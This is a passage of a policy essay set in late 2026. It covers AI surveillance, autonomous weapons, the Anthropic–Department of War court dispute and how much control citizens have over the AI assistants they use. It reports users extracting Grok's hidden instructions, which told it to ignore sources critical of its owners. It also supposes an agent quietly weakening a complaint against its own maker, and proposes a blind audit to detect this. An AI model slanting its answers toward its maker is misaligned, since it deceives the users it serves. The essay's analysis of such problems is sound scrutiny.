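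Other governments use AI to watch for dissent. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, describes accounts that OpenAI linked to China and banned in February 2025. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to report them to the Chinese authorities. Russia's Oculus system detects and suppresses banned text online and monitors people who share it. Iranian agencies have used software to estimate the public's mood.

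### Whether surveillance reduces protest

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

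Local police bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases of facial recognition rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the claim that AI lets rulers rely on fewer enforcers, although it also shows that they need skilled people to work with the software.

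Measuring the effect on later protests was harder because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people in a given prefecture protest too. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police technology was responsible, rather than something else about places that buy a lot of AI.

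Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data on unrest come from news reports, so a prefecture that got better at keeping protests out of the news would also look calmer. The study covers facial recognition before 2020 in a country that already had many other ways to punish protesters. A face match is less frightening where courts protect demonstrators, so the effect could be much smaller in a democracy.

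By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (2021) found that, among 125 countries between 2000 and 2019, those that monitored social media more had more protests, though the link was absent in a smaller group of countries. Surveillance may sometimes provoke protests, but governments probably also monitor more where they already face them. The Chinese study deals with that problem much better, so it deserves more weight.

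Counting protests also misses people who never try to organise one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) connects AI surveillance with self-censorship and limited political engagement. A tenant who thinks the landlord's cameras recognise faces may not go to a first organising meeting, and a database of unrest would not record that.

### Force in December 2026

AI already helps armies choose whom to attack. Hussain mentions reports about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Investigators reported that the Pentagon's Maven system included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence, though it is unclear how much the military relied on it. Barak doesn't think a large model in a distant data centre is suitable for steering a weapon. Autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they can keep going when an enemy jams their radio link, which requires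 the AI to run on the drone itself.

The Pentagon is trying to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memo also required the armed services to create careers in robotics. These machines will therefore still need people to operate and maintain them, at least at first, though probably fewer and more specialised people than an infantry division would need.

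Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. Legislators who wanted to restrict what the command could do at home would have to write the limits into law, because doing nothing might not stop it.

Plans for policing are more modest. ICE plans to spend millions on robot dogs for "officer safety", according to an August 2026 headline on the site that published Cox's article. A robot that goes through a door first still works alongside officers, but it could make them more willing to enter a building full of hostile people.

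International rules won't change this any time soon. In November 2026, the 128 member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. But they couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Even a binding agreement might do little to protect protesters, because the convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A government could follow it abroad and still use armed drones against a general strike at home. To prevent that, a country would need a domestic law, such as Forethought's suggested ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens.

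### Cheap drones

Cheap drones have helped weaker forces hold out against stronger ones. Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about weapons and democracy, gave Ukraine, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen as examples. One argued that drones have made ordinary infantry in Ukraine as important as ever and expensive armoured vehicles relatively less important. The reader also said that Iran had overwhelmed its neighbours' air defences with cheap drones and occasionally shot down jets worth about $100 million using missiles with off-the-shelf chips. Another noted that many people had expected the Houthis to collapse within weeks.

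Ukraine, Iran and the Houthis have each resisted a stronger side, but none of them is a group of citizens without territory. Ukraine and Iran are states with factories and taxes, and the Houthis govern a large area and have had Iranian support. Myanmar's resistance groups are closer to that. After the 2021 coup, they bombed soldiers with converted commercial drones, but they lost part of their advantage after the army bought many drones and jammers.

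Supply is probably the biggest limit. If a drone costs $500, a group with $50,000 can buy 100 of them, while a government with $5 billion can buy ten million. Cheap weapons therefore help the weaker side most while its opponent still relies on expensive ones. The Pentagon wants to get its own forces out of that position, and the memo gives the new command the task of "winning the cost exchange". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) also reports a separate push to speed up defences against drones.

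Pilots also need skill. One of the essay's readers thought drone warfare might therefore favour democracy, because a country would have to keep a large class of capable young people loyal. AI on the drone could overcome jamming and make flying easier, which would help a small group with few trained pilots. A government would also need fewer of those capable young people.

Cheap drones are even less useful to people who want to stay within the law. If rent strikers launched armed attacks, the police and most of the public would treat their strike as terrorism. Violent campaigns also rarely succeed.

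### Whether robots can hold territory

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that modern democracy grew partly because wars needed huge numbers of willing people, and that robots could end this need. An unpopular government could then ignore mass protests, as long as it controlled the automated infrastructure.

(The history is disputable. One reader pointed out that longbows, pikes and gunpowder were challenging mounted knights centuries before democracy became common. Others thought that democracy depends on whether the best fighters come from a class too large to bribe and too skilled to ignore, as in Athens.)

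Another reader thought the essay underestimated how hard it is to occupy a country. Winning battles is easier than persuading people to cooperate afterwards, and without cooperation a government gets little out of a modern economy. The reader claimed "no amount of robots" could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. Shooting protesters could start the same kind of struggle at home, and the reader guessed that governments lose such struggles 5% to 20% of the time.

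The opposing view is that a ruler with robots would need only the mine, not the population's cooperation. The robots could guard the mine, and its output would go into making more robots. A third person in the discussion said the disagreement seemed to depend on whether the government was willing to use mass violence.

Geography also affects how easily a government can protect its assets from citizens. If a mine has a ten-kilometre fence and the government puts one robot every 50 metres, it needs 200 robots. Guarding a 500-kilometre railway to the coast in the same way takes 10,000, and saboteurs can attack wherever the guards are weakest. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could keep the oil money partly because the wells are offshore, where angry citizens can't easily reach them. An economy of shops, farms and power lines is much harder to run against the will of the people who live among them.

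Surveillance could give rulers a way to keep control without either persuading people or killing them all. Insurgents survive largely by hiding among civilians, so a government that could identify them would need far fewer robots. Suppose 1,000 of a region's million people are fighters, and software flags 90% of the fighters but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 fighters and almost 10,000 innocent people, and arresting them all would probably create more fighters than it removed. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, the government would arrest about 100 innocent people along with the 900 fighters.

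The claim that no number of robots would be enough seems too strong. It is most convincing while surveillance makes many mistakes and the economy is spread out and needs local workers. It would be much weaker if a ruler had accurate surveillance and drew revenue from a few automated sites.

### What citizens can do with AI against surveillance

Encryption is probably citizens' best technical protection, because it doesn't depend on their having as much computing power as the state. Even a rich agency can't read a well-encrypted message unless it gets into a phone or persuades someone in the conversation to hand the message over. Barak wants developers to build similar protections into AI. But encryption doesn't hide where people go. The tenants' messages could stay secret while location data like ICE's showed forty phones in the same basement every Tuesday.

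Barak also thinks AI can expand oversight as much as surveillance. At Patel's price, $20 would pay for AI to read about 300,000 pages of contracts, budgets and police reports. A residents' group could check every purchase its city's police had made in ten years, which only a large newspaper could have attempted before.

Citizens still have to obtain the records. Cox relied mainly on public records requests for his article on the face-scanning app. Court cases can also force the release of records. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, describes court documents from Maine that revealed how information ICE holds about people can reach border officers. An AI assistant can write a hundred records requests in an afternoon, but the agency can take months to answer them or withhold the important parts.

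Exposure has sometimes changed what police do. By 2020, police departments in Los Angeles and Chicago had refused to use Clearview's facial recognition, according to The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*. A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union later made Clearview stop selling to private companies, and Canada's privacy regulator ruled against it in 2021. But ICE expanded its use of facial recognition a few years later. Local victories evidently don't stop a national government that has its own databases, though a ruling against ICE in the Illinois case might.

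Citizens can also watch officials by filming arrests, comparing the footage with police reports and looking for officers with repeated complaints, and AI makes all of this faster. But a government can respond to a video by arresting the person who filmed it, while citizens who identify an abusive officer have to ask a prosecutor, a judge or the voters to act. Like Krier's automated audits, citizen monitoring helps only where those institutions still work.

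### Evidence that would settle the balance

ICE plans to give local police a face-scanning app. If agencies receive it at different times, researchers could test its effects by comparing places that have it with places still waiting. They would need to count how many people attended demonstrations and how many returned for later ones, because counting only the protests would miss people who stayed away out of fear. They should also record wrongful stops and the number of officers needed for each arrest. The sceptics' case against facial recognition would be stronger if attendance fell and police needed fewer officers per arrest. If attendance held up and courts punished misuse, the technology would look much less dangerous in a democracy than it does in China.

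A similar test could measure oversight. Researchers could give citizens' groups in half of a large set of cities AI tools and legal help with records requests, then count how many officials lost their jobs, faced charges or changed a policy as a result. The number of abuses the groups discovered would be less informative, since it would probably rise even if nothing happened to anyone responsible.

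The wars of the next few years may provide evidence about how well robots can occupy territory, which nobody can ethically test by experiment. The most worrying sign would be a government using mostly machines and few soldiers to hold a hostile town for a year, without mass killing or expulsion, while the town's factories kept working. If governments could hold only isolated mines or oil terminals this way, people who live and work in ordinary cities would still have a good deal of leverage.

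## Who controls the assistant a citizen relies on

Citizens who use AI to read police contracts or organise a rent strike mostly do it on somebody else's computers, so even an obedient AI may follow orders from someone other than its user. The provider can give it instructions that the user never sees, and a government can give orders to the provider.

### From the tenant's phone to the data centre

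Suppose the tenant asks an assistant for help writing to the neighbours about withholding rent. The request starts on a phone, in an app from Apple's or Google's store. It crosses a phone company's network to the provider's servers, where software checks the tenant's account and country. The servers add the provider's hidden instructions and may run the request through a filter for forbidden topics. The model then writes an answer that depends partly on how the provider trained it. The provider usually keeps a copy of the exchange.

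Someone can interfere at each of these points. Police who get into the phone can read the chats on it whatever the provider does, although American police generally need a warrant. The app store can also stop offering the app. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it, though no court had ordered the removal. Apple could remove an AI assistant in response to the same kind of demand.

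A government can also order phone companies to disconnect everyone, usually under emergency powers or the terms of their licences. Iran cut off nearly all internet traffic on 8 January 2026 as protests spread. A rented assistant is useless during a shutdown, which is probably when protesters would most want one. But a shutdown also hurts shops, banks and the government's own supporters, so it's poorly suited to targeting a single tenants' union.

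Bans by country or account are more selective. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. Providers also choose to exclude countries themselves. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been using its models anyway. Providers' terms generally let them close individual accounts too. A tenant whose account is closed the week before a hearing may lose months of notes as well as the assistant.

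### Chat records as evidence

Police and courts can demand the provider's copy of a chat. Under OpenAI's policy, American police can get account details with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. They need a warrant for what people wrote. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police need a warrant to read stored emails, and judges may well treat chats the same way. Patel's claim in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with companies is therefore too broad.

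A warrant can also reveal who wrote something. In a case Forbes reported in October 2025, Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify a person suspected of running child abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some ChatGPT prompts, and the investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over details of the account used to write them. Most people would approve of this use. The same method could identify the author of a protest leaflet, though a judge should first ask for evidence of a crime.

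In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have erased, including those users had deleted. The order lasted until late September and affected huge numbers of people with no connection to the case. It exempted customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan for large organisations, so a big landlord with that plan would have had more privacy than its tenants. The court later made OpenAI give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

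An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand records directly from the user. Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, so the other side can't see them, but chats with an assistant may not be. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer. The same month, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, which he treated as her preparation for the case. A tenant who tells an assistant about a weak point in their case therefore takes a risk they wouldn't take with a lawyer.

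### Rules about what an assistant may say

China has the best-known content rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that encourages people to overthrow the government. They must also act against users who break the law with the service, and report them. A 2024 technical standard called for providers to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse, and to make sure they refused at least 95%.

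In January 2025, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek declined to answer journalists' questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Users can at least see a refusal like that. If a tenant in China asked how to organise a strike and got vague advice to contact the authorities, the tenant might not realise that a rule had shaped the answer.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the clearest conflict so far over who sets an AI's limits, which began with a military contract. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. In autumn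 2025 the department asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it as a supplier. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to produce what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

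Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, one of his senior officials emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

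Hegseth had made the designation under two separate laws, as Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains, so the company challenged it in two courts on 9 March. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

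The government argues that an army can't plan around a tool that might refuse to work. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority thought this gave the department good reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

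Patel, who is generally on Anthropic's side, says he would probably have turned down the deal too. He imagines Elon Musk selling satellite internet to the military while reserving the right to cancel if he decides that a war lacks Congress's approval. That condition would give a private company the power to shut off equipment that soldiers depend on, even though it sounds reasonable. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that an elected president, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate.

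Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. Patel adds a reason to distrust a promise of "lawful" use. For years, the National Security Agency collected nearly every American's phone records under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency argued that all of them were relevant because some might be useful.

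Anthropic also denied having a kill switch. The California court found it undisputed that the company can't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. The department also tests each new model before using it. One refusal that the government cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed that he did not object to the use of Claude in the military operation.

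The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The California judge, Rita Lin, concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that Anthropic's speech couldn't have been the cause, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted only when contract talks collapsed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

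The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

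On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. So at the start of December 2026, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the California ruling remains in force against the wider campaign to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

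### Pressure on providers

The dispute shows that a government can make refusal very expensive without passing a new law. The California court accepted evidence that the measures together could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026. Patel lists other ways to hurt a provider: delaying permits for power plants for its data centres, opening antitrust cases, or quietly warning its chip suppliers. Anthropic could afford to resist, but a smaller provider might give in before a judge heard the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

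The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether it could use that law to make a company retrain a model. The refusal didn't deprive the military of AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Defense Department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

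Nobody in the dispute asked for citizens' chats or tried to change what Claude tells the public. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also depended on the government being a customer that wanted particular terms. Anthropic's free-speech argument would probably be much stronger if officials told a provider to stop helping tenants organise, because they would then be regulating other people's conversations.

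Like the tenant, the Pentagon was a user that didn't want its provider to decide what it could do. It also had most of what a worried citizen would want from a private assistant, since Anthropic couldn't read its prompts, alter its model or switch the model off. But it was still subject to any limits Anthropic had built in during training. A citizen who is unhappy with those limits can change provider, as the Pentagon did, but can't threaten the old one.

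### A complaint against the maker

In his essay for Free Systems, Hall asks what happens when a user tells an AI agent to file a complaint against the agent's maker. An open refusal would do little harm, because the user could switch to a rival. A complaint that left out the best argument would be worse, because the user might send it without noticing the omission.

Companies have already adjusted assistants in their owners' favour. In February 2025, users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to show its hidden instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. Users could not find a bias that came from training this way, because it would not appear in the instructions.

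Hall wants verifiable guarantees that an agent follows its user's instructions and not the company's. Researchers could start by taking 1,000 real complaints about AI companies, swapping the companies' names at random, and having each provider's model write the complaint letters. Consumer lawyers would then score the letters without knowing which model wrote each one. If a model averaged 7.8 out of 10 against rivals and 6.9 against its own maker, the scores would show a clear pattern that no single letter would reveal. Regulators would have to repeat the test without warning, because a company could train its model to do well on a known set of complaints.

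Competition among providers also helps. Patel likes Amodei's idea that companies should build AIs with different values and let users choose among them. A user with a complaint about Anthropic could write it with Google's model. Switching providers works badly when they all have the same interest, for example when a user campaigns for a tax on AI companies or a law forcing them to accept outside reviewers.

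### Running a model at home

The usual answer to all of this is to download an open-weight model and run it oneself. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Ergo, a new American open model, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5, a strong closed model, passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

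A model some months behind is good enough for the housing code and for most letters. Finding a machine to run it on is the bigger difficulty. Mistral's Large 4, an open model from France, has a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has perhaps 32. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes for about $9,500, and hobbyists used it to run a compressed version of a somewhat smaller DeepSeek model at just under 20 tokens a second.

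That is fast enough for a letter but very slow for a large job. One 50-million-token attempt, at the mix of input and output assumed earlier, includes five million tokens of output, which the machine would need almost three days to write. The computer's price, spread over four years, comes to about $200 a month, ten times the price of a subscription. A laptop can run a model of around 30 billion parameters, which needs about 15 gigabytes, but such a model is much less capable.

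A group could share a proper server. Suppose 400 households buy eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, at an assumed $30,000 per chip.

1. The chips cost $240,000, or $600 per household. Over four years, that is $12.50 a month.
2. If the server draws 10 kilowatts all the time and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each household pays about $2.70 a month for power.
3. A part-time engineer at $2,000 a month adds $5 each.

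The total is about $20 a month per household, the same as a subscription. But the households would have to pay most of it upfront, and the server would slow down when many of them used it at once. The association would itself become a provider, so if it kept logs, a court could order it to hand them over, and its engineer could read them.

Renting time on an open model from a hosting company is cheaper. The host can read what the user types, but if it raises its prices or closes the user's account, the user can use the same model through another host.

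A downloaded model keeps working after a ban. Italy's regulator acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but people who had the weights could still use them. A local copy also works during an internet shutdown, as long as there is electricity, although it can't look anything up online or send messages.

Downloading a model doesn't remove what its maker trained into it. DeepSeek's models avoided some political topics even when downloaded, until other developers retrained them. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). That was probably a responsible decision, but Moonshot made it, not the user. A group with enough money could retrain the model, but a single tenant would have to trust someone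 else's retrained version.

People who rely on open models depend on developers to keep releasing new ones. Alibaba has released many open models, but in November 2026 it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. If a tenant relied on an open model that never got a successor, their assistant would fall further behind their landlord's every year.

Chips are another point of control. Nvidia designs most of the chips for large models, a Taiwanese company makes them, and the American government decides which countries can buy the best ones. The government can't easily disable a chip already in someone's basement. That could change if chips came with remote locks. *Superintelligence Strategy* would use such locks to give each citizen a share of computing power, but they could also let a government switch off a private machine.

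### Private modes

Most people won't buy a server, so a provider that can't read their chats would be very useful. Meta compares the private mode it promises with encryption on WhatsApp, but the comparison is a little misleading. WhatsApp's servers only pass on scrambled messages, which the recipient's phone unscrambles. An AI model has to work on the actual words, so some computer in the data centre must unscramble them.

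Companies such as Apple, and Meta for some WhatsApp features, try to keep chats private from their own staff by running the model in sealed areas inside the server's chips. The server first sends the phone a signed statement of which software it is running. The phone checks this against a published list and encrypts the request so that only the sealed area can read it. The model answers from inside that area, and the software then erases the conversation. If everything works, the provider's staff can't see the chat and have no log to give the police.

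The user now has to trust the chipmaker and whoever checks the published software. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from sealed areas of this kind with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the server, which the provider has but a hacker abroad would not.

A government can also order a provider to weaken the design itself. In early 2025, according to widespread press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users, who at least found out that they had lost the protection. If a provider instead obeyed such an order by changing its software, outside experts might notice, because the new version would have to appear on the published list.

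Meta's essay also calls on AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. That is difficult if nobody can read the conversations. The model could look for misuse from inside the sealed area and report it, but then the user's own agent would be informing on them, and the company or the government would decide what counted as misuse. Most users might accept this for bomb-making, but a tenant in a country that bans strikes would have good reason to object, since planning a strike could count as misuse.

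### A legal duty of loyalty

An assistant that keeps a user's data private can still give advice that suits its maker. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put a client's interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. Hall wants something like this for AI agents. Because an AI can't be sued, the duty would have to fall on the provider. A user could then claim compensation if the provider had, for example, instructed the assistant to discourage complaints or to recommend flats from landlords who paid the provider.

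Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. A lawyer can turn down a client with a conflicting interest, but a company that earns money from advertising has a conflict with nearly every user. For AI agents, this suggests that the duty would work best for providers funded by subscriptions, or if the law banned payments from the other side. Users would also need a way to detect disloyalty, such as the name-swapping test, and a court to hear their claims, but many providers' terms send disputes to private arbitration.

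A duty of loyalty wouldn't protect users from the state, because a provider, like a lawyer, must obey a valid court order. Legislators would have to create a privilege for chats to keep them out of court, and Sam Altman has called for such a privilege. It would help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, but it would also protect OpenAI from some demands for its records and make some crimes harder to prove.

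| Threat | Model on one's own machine | Sealed private mode | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider reads chats or trains on them | Prevents it | Prevents it if the seal holds | Lets users sue if they find out |
| Police or an opponent demand the provider's logs | No provider has any | Few or no logs exist | No protection without a new privilege |
| The assistant favours its maker | Hidden instructions go, but bias from training can remain | No protection | Its main purpose |
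| The state dictates what the model may say | Users can pick or retrain another model | No protection | No protection |
| An account or country ban | A downloaded copy keeps working | No protection | Might require notice and reasons |
| An internet shutdown | Local advice still works | No protection | No protection |
| Someone seizes the phone or computer | No protection unless the user has locked it well | Little protection for chats on the phone | No protection |

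A tenants' union could use both a rented model and one it runs itself. It could use the best rented model for legal research, where quality matters most and the questions reveal little, and a weaker model of its own for work involving its membership list and strike plans. It would then get worse advice on strategy than the landlord, who has less reason to hide plans from a provider or the police.
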